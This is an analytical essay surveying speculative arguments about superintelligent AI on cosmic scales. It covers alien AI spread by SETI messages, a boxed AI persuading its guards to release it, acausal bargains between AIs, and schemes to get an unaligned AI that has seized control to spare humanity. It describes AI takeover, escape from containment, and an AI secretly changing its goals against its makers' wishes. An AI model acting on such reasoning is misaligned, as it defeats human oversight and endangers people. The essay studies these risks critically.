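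Two powers could merge their aims instead of dividing space, and agree that every galaxy should serve both. For example, one might want as much computation as possible and the other might want living planets left alone. If they divide the galaxies equally and each ignores the other's aim in its own half, each gets about half of what it wants. If they agree to spare living planets everywhere and use the rest for computation, both get almost everything, because living planets are a tiny fraction of the available matter.

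A merger is worth little to powers that want the same matter for incompatible purposes. Each side would also have to check that the other's machines had really adopted the joint aim in every galaxy and would keep it permanently, whereas a border is easier to inspect. Mergers therefore seem most likely between powers whose aims hardly conflict and whose machines can be inspected. Other powers would probably settle for a border.

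A border that held for long enough would become permanent. As Olson notes, the expansion of the universe will eventually isolate small groups of galaxies from one another. Powers in different groups will then be unable to fight each other.

### Whether distant colonies would share one aim

The same isolation would separate a founder from its colonies. Olson calculates that if probes travel at nearly light speed, colonies in seven of every eight galaxies the probes reach will never be able to send a message home. A message can get back only from galaxies less than half as far away as the most distant one the probes can reach, and a sphere of half the radius has an eighth of the volume. At half light speed, about 70 per cent of the galaxies would still be cut off.

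Lane and Walton expect colonies hundreds or thousands of light-years apart to diverge. Armstrong and Sandberg think a plan with only two jumps could keep one aim throughout. If each jump carried a one per cent chance of an undetected change in a colony's aim, about 98 per cent of colonies would still have the original aim after two jumps. About 37 per cent would after a hundred jumps, and only about one in 23,000 after a thousand.

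But a colony has billions of years to change after it arrives. Its machines would have to learn about conditions the founder never foresaw, and anything that learns may come to interpret its instructions differently. Making the colony's aim unchangeable would prevent some of this, but it might also make the colony less able to deal with a rival.

Some aims would also turn perfect copies into rivals. If two identical machines each want to survive and control as much as possible, they are competitors from the moment they separate. They would not compete if they only wanted digits of pi calculated, since it wouldn't matter which of them did the work. A founder afraid of rivals would therefore have to be careful not to give its colonies the same fear for their own survival.

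An interview published by 80,000 Hours points out that our descendants may eventually be too dispersed to coordinate, so we might want to decide beforehand on some things that should be true for all of them. Enforcing those decisions would be difficult if defence is as strong as Millidge believes. The distance that protected a colony from foreign powers would also protect it from its founder, unless the founder had put loyal guards in every galaxy from the beginning.

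## Taking over a civilisation by sending it a message

An expanding civilisation might be able to take over planets in other galaxies by radio, without sending guards, probes or anything else solid. Its message could persuade the receivers to build a machine or run a program, which could then use their world to transmit the message further. An alien AI could absorb one planet after another in this way.

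In *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse*, Cooper (2026) traces the idea to *A for Andromeda*, a 1961 BBC series co-written by the astronomer Fred Hoyle. Scientists in the story receive instructions for a computer, build it, and find that it is trying to take over humanity. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec extended the idea by having the program use the planet's resources to send out copies of itself, so that it spreads.

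### Turchin's version

Turchin's *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI* (the search for extraterrestrial intelligence) describes in detail how such a message could work. The sender first attracts attention with a beacon, such as a star that dims in an obviously artificial pattern. A weaker transmitter nearby repeats a longer message, which contains pictures that teach a language, a reason to cooperate, the design of a simple computer and a program to run on it. Only the program is essential. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other given enough time and memory, so the receivers could use machines they already owned. At the 100 bits a second that Turchin suggests, a gigabyte would take about two and a half years to arrive.

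The message might offer cures, protection from an enemy, access to a galactic library or power over rival receivers. Turchin worries at least as much about how many people would have a copy. If ten thousand people had copies, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of running the message, the chance that nobody ran it would be about one in 22,000. Governments that would rather not run it might do so anyway, for fear that another government would run it first.

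Turchin expects the program to outwit the people who ran it, gain control of industry and turn the Solar System into another transmitter. Like Berezin's expander, it could do this without hating anyone.

### When a signal beats a ship

A message has an advantage over a ship only if ships are much slower than light and the sender is far away. From 100 million light-years away, a signal arrives 100 million years before a probe travelling at half the speed of light.

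But commenters on Turchin's earlier essay, *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search*, pointed out that a message works only on a civilisation that has radio telescopes but no powerful AI of its own, whereas probes can use almost any planet. If a civilisation is at that stage for one century of its planet's five billion years, a message that passes once has about one chance in 50 million of arriving during that century. The sender would have to keep transmitting for millions of years, and a message that arrived before the sender's probes would warn anyone able to resist them.

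The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence would send probes at very nearly the speed of light and have no use for messages. Over 100 million light-years, a signal would arrive only a million years before Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes. In a working draft, *The Risks Connected with Possibility of Finding Alien AI Code During SETI*, Turchin replies that nobody knows how fast probes can go, and that they also need time to accelerate, brake and multiply. He adds, correctly, that Yudkowsky's objection would make all of SETI pointless, since the aliens would arrive along with the evidence of them, but this doesn't make the objection wrong.

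A broadcast also weakens with distance, so it needs four times the power to be equally strong at twice the range. To overcome this, Turchin suggests that a civilisation could use its whole galaxy as a screen, dimming some of a billion stars so that each star represented one bit. But he concedes in the earlier essay that anyone capable of engineering on that scale might also be able to build ships that travel at nearly light speed.

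For the scheme to work, young civilisations must also be common enough to provide victims, but few can become expanders, because their probes would otherwise get everywhere first. Turchin thinks the most likely reason so few would expand is that most die out. A hostile message would therefore suggest that humanity's prospects are poor, even if nobody ran it.

### Messages that get themselves copied

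A message that persuades its receivers to pass it on will become more common than one that doesn't, whatever its author intended. Turchin estimates that humanity devotes about a hundred-millionth of its resources to sending messages to the stars, while a captured civilisation might devote a tenth or more. One captured civilisation would then send as much as ten million free ones. The process might begin by accident, for instance if copying errors removed the limits on a harmless research program meant to report home.

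The comparison assumes that free civilisations are all as quiet as ours. If one in a thousand of those ten million spent a tenth of its resources on honest broadcasts, there would be 10,000 loud honest senders for each captured one. The captured side could still catch up by multiplying, but nobody knows whether the message would be more likely to spread or die out. If every captured world captured two more, one would become more than 10,000 in fourteen generations, which would take about 1.4 billion years if the message had to travel 100 million light-years each time. If every captured world captured fewer than one other on average, the message would die out.

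Selection also favours any message that gets copied, whether or not it deceives its readers. An honest encyclopedia that included a request to pass it on might spread too. Turchin thinks destructive messages would outcompete others because the most powerful transmitter would use up all the matter and energy in a planetary system.

### A one per cent chance of extinction

In the earlier essay, Turchin estimates the risk by multiplying six probabilities.

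| Condition | Turchin's estimate |
|---|---|
| Alien civilisations exist within communicating distance | 10% |
| An AI small enough to transmit is possible | 90% |
| Civilisations able to carry out such an attack exist within range | 50% |
| Humans find the signal while they are still vulnerable | 50% |
| The attack succeeds | 90% |
| Its success causes human extinction | 80% |

The product is 1.62 per cent, which he rounds to a one per cent chance of human extinction this century, accurate to within a factor of ten or so. All six numbers are guesses, and the first is hard to reconcile with his view that humans are probably alone in the observable universe. If the first number were one in a thousand, the product would be about 0.016 per cent.

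Turchin expected humanity to be vulnerable for about twenty years, until around 2030, when an AI might be able to protect it. If the chance of finding a signal was spread evenly over those years, sixteen years without one would also reduce his estimate, to about 0.3 per cent. His later paper gives no overall probability and calls the risk minor, though serious enough to justify precautions.

### Carrigan's call for precautions

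Richard Carrigan, a particle physicist at Fermilab, had already asked for precautions in *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004) and in a longer paper two years later, which Centauri Dreams summarises in *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006). Carrigan estimated that everything a person learns up to the end of graduate school would fit into one to ten gigabytes, and argued that sending that much between stars would take few resources. A message could easily be so large that nobody could tell what it was for. He wanted scientists to study any signal on isolated computers before it reached the internet.

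Much of the reaction concerned computer viruses, because volunteers were then analysing radio data on millions of home computers for the SETI@home project. Critics answered that a virus must exploit the details of a particular kind of machine, which an alien author would never have seen. The security expert Marcus Leech, in *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*, found parts of Carrigan's case unsupportable, and Schneier, in *A Science-Fiction Movie-Plot Threat*, called it the most bizarre movie-plot threat to date. One reader of Centauri Dreams observed that if a signal did infect our computers, that would be strong evidence that somebody on Earth had written it.

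These replies work against a virus, which runs without permission, but not against a Trojan horse, a program that people choose to run because they want what it seems to offer. Turchin's scenario depends entirely on a Trojan horse.

### Can anyone make a message safe?

Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, argue that no precaution can guarantee that a complex message is safe. People could print a simple message, such as a picture in black and white dots, and study it on paper, so that any danger would come from its meaning. A long message would probably need a computer. If the sender had compressed it, unpacking it might take billions of steps, and the instructions for unpacking it would themselves be a program.

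Hippke and Learned then suppose that the message contains an AI, and that its receivers run it in a sealed computer on the Moon with bombs ready to destroy it. The experiment is useless unless somebody talks to the AI. It might offer a cure for cancer in return for slightly more computing power, or promise a guard that it will save his dying daughter. If the news leaked, a public hoping for cures or salvation might demand its release. They conclude that if the AI has some chance of escaping in every period, it will eventually get out.

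If the chance of escape is a constant one per cent each year, it adds up to 63 per cent over a century. But nobody has to run the computer for that long, and over five years the chance is about 5 per cent. If better security halved the yearly risk every year, the total would never exceed 2 per cent. No prison is perfect, but a short and careful experiment might still be worth the risk.

That leaves a choice between destroying a complex message and accepting some danger. Destroying it works only if nobody else can receive it, and nobody could contain a repeating signal that amateurs could pick up. Hippke and Learned believe that the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large, and they "strongly encourage" people to read whatever arrives. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that nobody can assess the technical risks of a complex message beforehand. Their advice is easier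 to accept for pictures and plain text, which could teach us a great deal without anyone running a program.

Turchin would accept a much larger gamble in desperate circumstances. If humanity had only a one per cent chance of surviving on its own, he argues, it should run a program that was as likely to save it as to kill it. In general, the gamble makes sense if the program is more likely to save us than we are to survive without it. But if selection fills the sky with deceitful messages, as Turchin believes, the chance that the program would save us is far lower than one half.

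For less desperate situations, he also proposes that nobody run a program or build a machine that a message describes, and that the discoverers keep the message's content and its source's position in the sky secret. Under the existing SETI protocol, they should instead announce a confirmed detection promptly and openly. The astronomer Michael Garrett, who is leading a revision of the protocol, told Cooper that the concern about hostile messages is legitimate. The draft revision covers secure storage of data but does not address this risk directly.

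Secrecy might make things worse. Other observatories have to confirm a signal, so many people would know about it early. If a government hid the content, its rivals would have the fear of missing out that Turchin describes. A ban on running alien programs looks more useful, although it would be hard to enforce once thousands of people had copies.

### Unknown minds and a missing signal

Many receivers might refuse. Turchin replies that a fraudster doesn't need to fool everyone, and that a sender who wanted a foothold in another galaxy would be content with one success in a hundred. This answers the objection only if the sender has many targets.

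The sender also has to guess how unknown minds think. Turchin argues that anyone with a radio telescope knows about electronics and can probably recognise pictures of its parts. Tests on Earth provide little support for this. In *Testing SETI Message Designs*, Busch and Reddick (2009) report that one of them wrote a 75-kilobit message and the other decoded it accurately, but both were scientists at Californian universities. *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (2017) points out that a truly blind test is impossible because it would need two civilisations that had developed astronomy independently.

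Receivers could run a program without understanding it, so the sender's task is easier than Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis's doubts about translation suggest. The program would still have to learn human languages, motives and weaknesses from whatever data people gave it. Turchin thinks the starting program could be small. He compares it to the part of the human genome that builds a baby's brain, which he puts at 15 megabytes or less. But a genome works only inside a living cell, and a baby needs years of care from adults who already know what babies require.

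Nobody has found such a message. In *SETI@home* (2025), researchers reduced fourteen years of detections to a few hundred candidates, which they are now observing again with a larger telescope. Astronomers have searched too little of the sky to rule out faint signals. Their failure to find strong ones is stronger evidence against Turchin's scenario, because a message that turned whole planetary systems into transmitters should produce strong signals from many directions. Turchin admits that selection between such messages should make strong signals common, and that we don't see them.

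### Warning others about Earth

Turchin notes that Earth could become the source of such a message once it had a powerful AI. A recent proposal is for humans to warn other civilisations, while humans still control the transmitters, that Earth may soon lose control of an AI. The warning would include advice not to run or build anything Earth describes until the recipients have somehow verified who is in charge on Earth.

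Supporters expect benefits on Earth too. An AI considering a takeover would have less to gain if its messages were going to fail elsewhere. We could also use the warning to ask other civilisations to treat the AI according to how it had treated its makers, which would give it a reason to spare us. And if aliens were already watching, they might think better of us for trying to warn others.

The warning would reach every civilisation ahead of the AI's first message by the same interval, because both travel at the speed of light. If humans sent it ten years before the AI began transmitting, civilisations around the nearest star and in Andromeda would both have ten years' notice. Supporters suggest aiming the warning at distant targets, which would have longer to prepare if the AI came in ships. In that case, though, the light from the AI's expansion would give them nearly as much notice as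 the warning.

Most of the AI's targets would probably never hear the warning. The range of a broadcast grows with the square root of its power, so an AI with a transmitter a million times as powerful as ours could reach a thousand times as far. For listeners with the same equipment, our warning would cover only a billionth of the volume of space that the AI's message covered. An AI that understood this would hardly change its plans, and one that relied on probes would have no reason to care. The AI could also broadcast its own message saying that the danger had passed.

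The warning might also attract attackers. Cato Unbound (2014) summarises a calculation by Robin Hanson, who found that even a small probability of a hostile listener outweighs the benefits of very loud signals. Supporters of the warning reply that anyone able to harm us can already see from our oxygen that Earth has life. But the warning would also reveal that Earth was about to produce a rival, and by Ou's reasoning few messages would be more likely to provoke a strike.

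Light delay limits this danger. An attack from fifty light-years away could not reach us until at least a century after we sent the warning, by which time the AI would probably exist or humans would have learned to control it. Turchin similarly thinks sending is less risky than listening, because our signals will have crossed at most a few hundred light-years by the time we have a strong AI. A warning would therefore be unlikely to bring disaster, but most of the few civilisations close enough to hear it would already have noticed Earth.

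Hippke and Learned make a simpler suggestion, that humans should never transmit code and should send only text, pictures and music in plain formats. If other well-meaning civilisations did the same, a young species would have good reason to suspect any program it received. This rule would not stop an AI that could get what it wanted with words alone.

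## A new superintelligence that expects an older one

An AI might also reach an agreement with a distant mind it has never heard from, by working out what that mind would agree to. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, describes how this could happen in his short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*. More than two billion years ago, near the centre of the Galaxy, a biological species switches on an AI called 9-tsiak, whose only goal is to maximise a quantity called A. Within milliseconds, 9-tsiak begins to worry about what other minds might exist.

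### An elder that exists only as a model

9-tsiak reasons that the universe is too old for it to be the first superintelligence, and that any older one will defeat it and put an end to A. It plans to build terrible weapons and use them to bargain for better terms of surrender. Since it thinks it can predict the negotiations, it sees no reason to wait. It simulates the entity it most fears in a sealed-off part of its mind and presents its demands to the simulation.

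The simulated elder replies that it is scared too. When it first woke up, it could not know that it was the oldest, so it also began by negotiating its surrender. It proposes that among all superintelligences, the stronger should protect the weaker one's values as long as this isn't too inconvenient. The two might adopt an average of their values, which Alexander calls a "values handshake", or the stronger might leave the weaker alone in its own star system.

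This is an acausal bargain, an agreement between agents who cannot communicate, in which each predicts the other's reasoning and acts on the prediction. Without the plot, the argument runs as follows:

1. A new superintelligence is probably not the first.
2. An older one could destroy it and, without a bargain, would.
3. Every superintelligence, including the oldest, starts out with the same doubts about its position.
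4. Each would rather have a guaranteed share than gamble on being the strongest.
5. Each can predict whether another would keep the bargain.
6. Each will still keep it after learning that it is the stronger.
7. Therefore each should protect any weaker one that would have done the same.

A story can't establish any of these premises, because its author decides what the elder says. Even within the plot, 9-tsiak gets agreement only from a model of an elder that it built itself, and an AI desperate to survive might build one that agreed too easily.

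The first premise is doubtful if Sandberg, Drexler and Ord are right that we could easily be alone in the observable universe. The second depends on distance. 9-tsiak assumes that a lead of a few days is decisive, which may be true on a single planet but not between stars. In Alexander's own example, two civilisations are 1,000 light-years apart. If one builds its AI 1,000 years before the other, both AIs spread at half the speed of light and neither can seize what the other holds, they meet 250 light-years from the younger one's home. The younger AI loses a lot of space but survives. It is doomed only if attack is much easier than defence.

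### What the bargain is worth

Suppose two AIs are equally likely to be the stronger, and the stronger would otherwise take everything. If each values resources in proportion to their amount, neither gains by promising the weaker a share, because the share it would receive if weaker equals the share it would give up if stronger. A reader of the story, aphyer, points out that such an AI would prefer a 50.001 per cent chance of the whole universe to a guaranteed half.

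The bargain is attractive to an AI that values each additional gain less than the last. For example, an AI might value its holdings at the square root of their share of the universe, so that one per cent is worth a tenth as much to it as the whole. If it has an even chance of being the stronger AI, and the weaker gets nothing without a bargain, its expected value is 0.5. If the stronger instead leaves the weaker one per cent, that rises to about 0.55.

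More generally, let p be the chance of being the weaker and s the share that the weaker keeps. The bargain is worth making for this AI if

p√s > (1 − p)(1 − √(1 − s)).

For a share of one per cent, p has to be above about 5 per cent. For a share of one star in 100 billion, p only has to be above about one in 600,000. An AI with this sort of goal can therefore find a small promise worthwhile even if it is almost sure of being the strongest. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount accepts only if it is more likely than not to be the weaker, however small the share.

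There are exceptions. Like neighboring powers, even two AIs of this kind can both gain from merging if their aims hardly conflict, or from a bargain that prevents a destructive war.

Another reader, Eponymous, noticed that the bargain becomes less equal once the AIs consider the date. An AI built early in the history of the universe has good reason to think it is among the oldest, so it will insist on a larger share. The more precise its estimate and the less it fears risk, the closer its share of the gains gets to everything. This seems to me a serious problem, because the bargain appeals least to the earliest expanders, whose agreement matters most because they would hold most of the space.

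### Why the elder might keep its word

A real elder that finds a weak newcomer already knows what 9-tsiak could not know. It gains nothing by giving up a star system now, so it will take everything if it judges each act only by what it will cause.

Alexander's answer refers to a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver who is very good at reading people finds a man stranded in the desert and offers to take him to town if he will pay on arrival. Once in town, the man gains nothing by paying. But the driver would have left him behind if he were the kind of person who wouldn't pay, so some decision theorists conclude that he should pay. They think an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before it learned its position. A superintelligence that didn't yet know whether it was strong or weak might have chosen a policy of mutual protection, and on this view it should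 keep to that policy after learning that it is strong.

The comparison is not exact. The man in the desert survived because the driver predicted he would pay, but the oldest superintelligence had nobody before it who could have spared it. It is more like a man who walked out of the desert by himself and then pays a driver because he might have needed a lift, and paying in that case is much harder to defend as self-interest.

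The elder also has a reason to spare newcomers that requires no unusual decision theory. Even if it is stronger than every agent it has met, something older and stronger may be on the way, travelling so close to the speed of light that the elder would see it only shortly before it arrived. If that power could find out how the elder had treated newcomers, perhaps from survivors or witnesses, the elder might fare better for having spared them. This reason weakens as the elder explores further and finds nobody.

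The elder also has to recognise newcomers that would have cheated. Suppose that the stronger AI protects only those it predicts would have protected it. Suppose also that each AI is equally likely to be the stronger, that protection means receiving a one per cent share, and that the value of a share grows with its square root. Honesty then beats cheating if others predict an AI correctly more than 52.5 per cent of the time. That is only slightly better than guessing, but cheats would work hard to be unpredictable. Readers of the story disagreed about whether an AI could prove its honesty by showing its source code. One objected that AIs are neural networks, which people train rather than program, so the code would contain no promise to read.

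If the older superintelligence never models newcomers, it will spare all of them or none for reasons unrelated to their promises, so a newcomer gets nothing in return for promising to protect others.

Threats are no more reliable. 9-tsiak opens by threatening to ruin a region of space about three light-years across. An elder that gave in would invite the same threat from every later newcomer, so it might decide never to give in. The elder's own first proposal avoids this problem because it offers protection in return for protection rather than relying on a threat.

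### Species that have not built an AI yet

So far the bargain protects only AIs, but Alexander extends it to biological life with a further demand from the elder. If 9-tsiak destroys a species that would have built the elder, the elder will never exist, so 9-tsiak must promise to spare any species that could one day build a superintelligence. The elder vows to destroy any AI that hasn't made this promise. 9-tsiak agrees, and also promises to send no signals or probes to such species and to disguise its engineering works. In the last scene, set in 2114, a human-built AI only sixty years old takes credit for the empty sky over Earth, since other AIs had held back for its sake before it existed.

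This part of the argument is weaker, because an AI that never comes into existence cannot punish anybody. A reader called Loquat suggests that a superintelligence would do better to make peace with every AI it meets and conquer every species that hasn't built one, much as established firms might collude to keep out new competitors. Other existing AIs could punish it, but they would risk a war with an opponent that had gained resources from its conquests, and they would be fighting for AIs that never existed and would have been their competitors.

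An AI could also keep the promise to spare a species without hiding from it. Alexander's elder worries that its makers might found a new religion after seeing stars vanish, and so give it different values. But another reader, Seth, points out that the AI such a species went on to build would owe its existence to the interference. Interference prevents some possible AIs and creates others, and Seth sees no reason to worry only about the ones it prevents. Alexander's bargain might give an AI some reason to leave a young species alive, but it is a poor explanation for why we see no sign of other civilizations.

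### Letters to a future AI

Several people have tried to use a new AI's uncertainty to persuade it to spare humans. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2017) gives an AI practical reasons not to exterminate humans. In a later version, Turchin says he is writing mainly for an unfriendly AI, since a benevolent one may not need to read it. The economist James Miller, with Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller, wrote *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (2023), which they hoped would be included in AI training data.

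The 2023 letter assumes an AI that neither loves nor hates humans but could use their atoms for something else. Many of its arguments rely on the AI's not knowing who is watching it or whom it will meet:

- The AI may be in a simulation that its makers built to test it.
- Aliens it meets later may trust it more if it treated its makers well, and may be able to tell surviving humans from copies it made afterwards.
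- Aliens may be watching Earth already. They evidently tolerate biological life, but might not tolerate a machine that turned everything into paperclips.
- The AI will have to send out agents that light delay prevents it from controlling. If it spares its own makers, it may help to establish a custom that protects it from them.

I find the last argument the most interesting, because the AI would know that these agents existed. But an agent whose goals had drifted far enough to make it dangerous might not care about custom either. The argument about watching aliens is weaker than it looks, because any aliens who have watched Earth for long enough have also let several mass extinctions happen, and may let a species die out as readily as they let it live.

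Chakrabarti (2025) revised the letter to make several of its claims more cautious. The original suggested that aliens in other branches of the universe might want humans to survive, but Chakrabarti writes that they might or might not. He warns the AI that it cannot know how watching aliens would interpret the killing of humans or any large engineering project. He also accepts that an agent might have overriding reasons to break the custom of sparing its makers. He asks the AI to preserve Earth's ecosystems as well, and adds that humans could help it understand other evolved societies it might meet. He concedes that the exercise is probably quixotic.

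In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* (2023), James Miller puts humanity's chance of survival at between 10 and 40 per cent. He thinks the best hope is that even an unaligned AI, one whose goals don't match its makers', might see some practical benefit in keeping humans alive and sharing a little of the universe with them.

### The price of one star

An AI that could otherwise use all of the Galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars would give up one part in 100 billion by leaving the Sun and its planets alone. Sparing them is worthwhile if

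qL > c,

where c is what the AI gives up, L is the penalty it might suffer for killing humans, and q is the amount by which sparing them lowers the chance of that penalty. If the penalty is the loss of the whole Galaxy, q has to be more than one in 100 billion. If the penalty is a tenth of the Galaxy, q has to be more than one in ten billion.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky argues that superintelligences would not spare Earth just because it needs so little of the Sun's light. Earth catches only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it.

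But Arnault might well pay $77 to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of losing his entire fortune, because that risk is an expected loss of $170. The comparison matters only if an AI would have a similar reason to give up a small share of its resources.

Sparing humans may also mean giving up much more than one star. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, considers an AI that wants to use Earth as its first industrial base. The quickest way to build and launch its probes might make the planet uninhabitable, so sparing humans could delay its expansion. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three galaxies out of reach, about one five-billionth of the total, which is close to Olson's figure. If each galaxy has 100 billion stars, a delay of a tenth of a millisecond loses one star, as much as sparing the Sun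 would.

The table shows how likely losing everything would have to be to justify each sacrifice, assuming the sacrifice eliminated the danger.

| What the AI gives up | What it could otherwise have | Chance of losing everything that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's share of sunlight | All the Sun's light | 1 in 2.2 billion |
| The Sun and its planets | The Galaxy | 1 in 100 billion |
| The Sun and its planets | All reachable galaxies | 1 in 1.5 × 10²¹ |
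| One year, with no rivals | All reachable galaxies | 1 in 5 billion |
| One year, with rivals 100 million light-years away | All reachable galaxies | At most 1 in 100 million |

The last row is Matolcsi's upper limit for an AI that is also losing ground to rivals. He doubts that sparing humans would delay the AI by as much as a year. A careful AI might need time anyway to make sure that its successors shared its goals, and it could build its factories on Mars. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for reaching other galaxies also dismantles Mercury rather than Earth. Even so, the AI would first have to get its machines from Earth to the other planet, and a delay of just a few hours would still be a far greater sacrifice than giving up the Sun.

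### Demands that cancel

As in Dam's model, unseen parties could count against either choice. A power that feared rivals, for example, might punish an AI for leaving alive a species able to build more AIs. If q₁ is the chance of punishment for killing humans and q₂ the chance of punishment for sparing them, sparing them is worthwhile only if

(q₁ − q₂)L > c.

An AI that knew nothing about the unseen powers could not tell whether the difference was positive. There is some reason to expect that it is, since powers descended from evolved species may sympathise with others like them, and advanced civilisations may share norms about how to treat younger ones. But Lane's information gatherers would value a living planet and still destroy its civilisation once it became dangerous. An AI that had to judge the difference to within one part in a billion could hardly trust its answer.

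Humans can't persuade an AI to spare them by offering it something of their own. The 2023 letter proposes that they keep producing data for the AI and look for other ways to be useful. But an AI powerful enough to exterminate them could take whatever they had, and could probably produce anything else more efficiently itself. The offer would have to come from someone whose resources the AI couldn't take.

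### Payment from humans who succeeded

Matolcsi suggests that luckier humans could reward an unaligned AI for sparing its makers. He imagines a civilisation like ours that builds an aligned superintelligence, one that shares its makers' aims, and spreads through the universe. It then runs many simulations of societies on the verge of building such a machine. If an unaligned AI takes over in one of them, it can pass the simulators' test by binding itself to leave the humans alive and free for at least a billion years. It must do this before it is clever enough to find out whether its world is real. The simulators then reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms the humans or starts testing whether its world is real before it commits, it can expect at best a server to run on.

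An AI that took over the real Earth could not rule out being in one of these simulations. If f is the chance that it is, sparing humans gains it ten planets with probability f and loses it one with probability 1 − f. It gains on average if f is more than one in eleven. If it would also lose galaxies through delay, ten planets would not be enough, and Matolcsi would raise the reward to cover the loss. He thinks the survivors would readily give up something like a ten-millionth of their resources.

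Matolcsi says the scheme involves no trick, despite his title. Humans in worlds where things went well offer resources to save humans in worlds where they did not, so the scheme is an acausal bargain with simulations added. It improves on the general appeal to unseen powers because it specifies who offers the resources, and they have a reason to care about humans in particular. But like Alexander's bargain, it works only on an agent that commits before it learns what situation it is in.

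Matolcsi wrote partly in answer to Nate Soares of MIRI, who replied in the discussion that followed on the website LessWrong. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, chance events split the universe into branches, and the survivors who give away resources in Matolcsi's argument might live in a branch where humans succeeded. Soares objected that there may be too few such branches. The outcome may already be almost fixed without our knowing which way, so a 20 per cent chance of success doesn't mean that 20 per cent of branches succeed. If success required 75 lucky quantum coin flips, there would be nearly 4 × 10²² failed branches for each successful one. Even if the survivors gave away everything they could reach, they would have less than one star to give for each failed branch.

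Matolcsi thinks history is more easily changed than that. He argues that if quantum chance, which affects even who is born, could alter the odds by only one part in 10²², then no individual's work could alter them by more, and Soares might as well leave AI safety and pay for malaria nets. Soares answered that he meant the figure for branches that split off at the very end, and agreed that 75 flips, starting fifty years ago, could very likely have saved us.

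That makes it hard to find a suitable payer. A branch that split off recently contains many of the same people, who might care about us, but it has probably failed in the same way. A branch that split off long ago, or an alien civilisation, may be more likely to succeed, but it would have an enormous number of other failures to pay for. Soares adds that the survivors would have to compete with other offers. For example, an AI elsewhere that wanted staples might promise to make two planets' worth of paperclips in its own world in return for one planet's worth of staples in this one.

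Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that an AI could use simulations too. After winning, it could run simulations that need little computing power, in which young AIs kill humans and nobody intervenes, until a real young AI would again be almost sure that it could safely do as it liked. He doubts that the number of simulations should matter. He thinks what humans can get from an AI depends only on their chance of winning and how much they would give it if they won. Matolcsi accepts this for an AI that calculates expected gains consistently, but would keep the simulations in case the first AI to take over reasons differently.

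Bushnaq's version can be put into numbers. If humans succeed with probability P and then pay a share x, an AI that loses c by sparing them should accept when

Px > (1 − P)c.

Using Matolcsi's figure of one ten-millionth, humans would have to succeed about once in 500 attempts for the bargain to work, if sparing them delayed the AI by a year and it had no rivals. If it had rivals as close as he allows for, the required rate would rise to one in eleven. The bargain might therefore work if success is merely unlikely, but not if the odds are anywhere near Soares's figure of one in 2⁷⁵.

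The survivors might also break their promise. Wei Dai doubted that people today can bind their successors. A child who vows to spend all his future money on comics will ignore the vow when he grows up. Matolcsi replied that the adult would probably keep a vow to spend one hundred-millionth of it, but Wei Dai thinks that people who value resources in proportion to their amount would mind losing even that. Wei Dai devised updateless decision theory, the best-known theory that tells an agent to keep to the policy it would have chosen in ignorance. He said that he no longer fully endorses it, which is a reason not to count on an older superintelligence following it. Turchin argued that a young AI couldn't know whether the humans would keep their promise either, but might put the chance at one half and still accept. In Matolcsi's example, that estimate would raise the required value of f from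 one in eleven to one in six.

Soares eventually accepted that aliens might bargain for something to happen to copies of human minds, though he wouldn't call that bamboozling an AI. The bargain would also do little for people who were in the AI's way during a takeover. Matolcsi expects that an AI that could gain a universe would use weapons of mass destruction if they improved its chances, even though it would lose part of its reward for each death.

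### An AI that does not think about aliens

All these arguments are meant to work on an AI that thinks hard about powerful minds it cannot see. Arbital, a website that explains problems in AI alignment, treats such thinking as a danger in itself. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* describes four ways in which it could go wrong:

- To predict a hostile superintelligence, the AI might have to simulate one in enough detail that the simulated mind escaped from its confinement and took over.
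- The AI might conclude that a distant superintelligence was probably simulating it. It would then come to believe that the real causes of its experiences were whatever that superintelligence wanted them to be.
- It might give in to blackmail. It could predict, for example, that a distant paperclip maximiser would do something terrible unless it changed its own goal to making paperclips and hid the change from its programmers.
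- While modelling an alien civilisation, it might create simulated people who could suffer.

9-tsiak does much of this in its first moments. It simulates the entity it most fears, gives in to a threat from it and takes on permanent commitments that its makers never asked for. The simulated elder in Alexander's story is kind to biological life, but another might have made different demands, and 9-tsiak's makers would have had no chance to object.

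Arbital proposes that engineers design the first advanced AI not to think about aliens. An AI that carries out limited tasks under human direction has no known need to think about them. But the restriction would be hard to build, because a sufficiently capable AI would naturally consider alien superintelligences if it thought about why humans haven't detected any aliens. Its designers would have to prevent it from asking a reasonable scientific question without damaging the rest of its reasoning.

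A commenter on the page doubts the danger, arguing that by the time an AI has enough computing power to simulate a hostile superintelligence, it will already be reasoning about how to think safely, and its designers will have had to make sure it judges its own weaknesses correctly. The commenter also worries that researchers will dismiss more serious warnings if they hear too many that sound crazy. The reply is that the danger comes from an AI whose designers have deliberately limited its goals, so that it uses only a fraction of its abilities. A hostile mind inside it would have no such limits, so it could win even if it were smaller than the AI.

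Arbital's rule is meant for a machine that its makers still control, while the letters and Matolcsi's bargain are for one that has escaped. The two precautions still conflict, because a machine that escaped with the rule intact would never consider who might be watching, so the possibility of being watched would give it no reason to spare anyone.

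## Bostrom's cosmic host and deference to unseen powers

Arbital's rule would stop an early AI from thinking about distant minds. Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) considers a superintelligence that does nearly the opposite, trying to work out what the most powerful beings in existence want and respecting it. The draft is sixteen pages of bullet points, and Bostrom hedges most steps of the argument.

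### What the host might be

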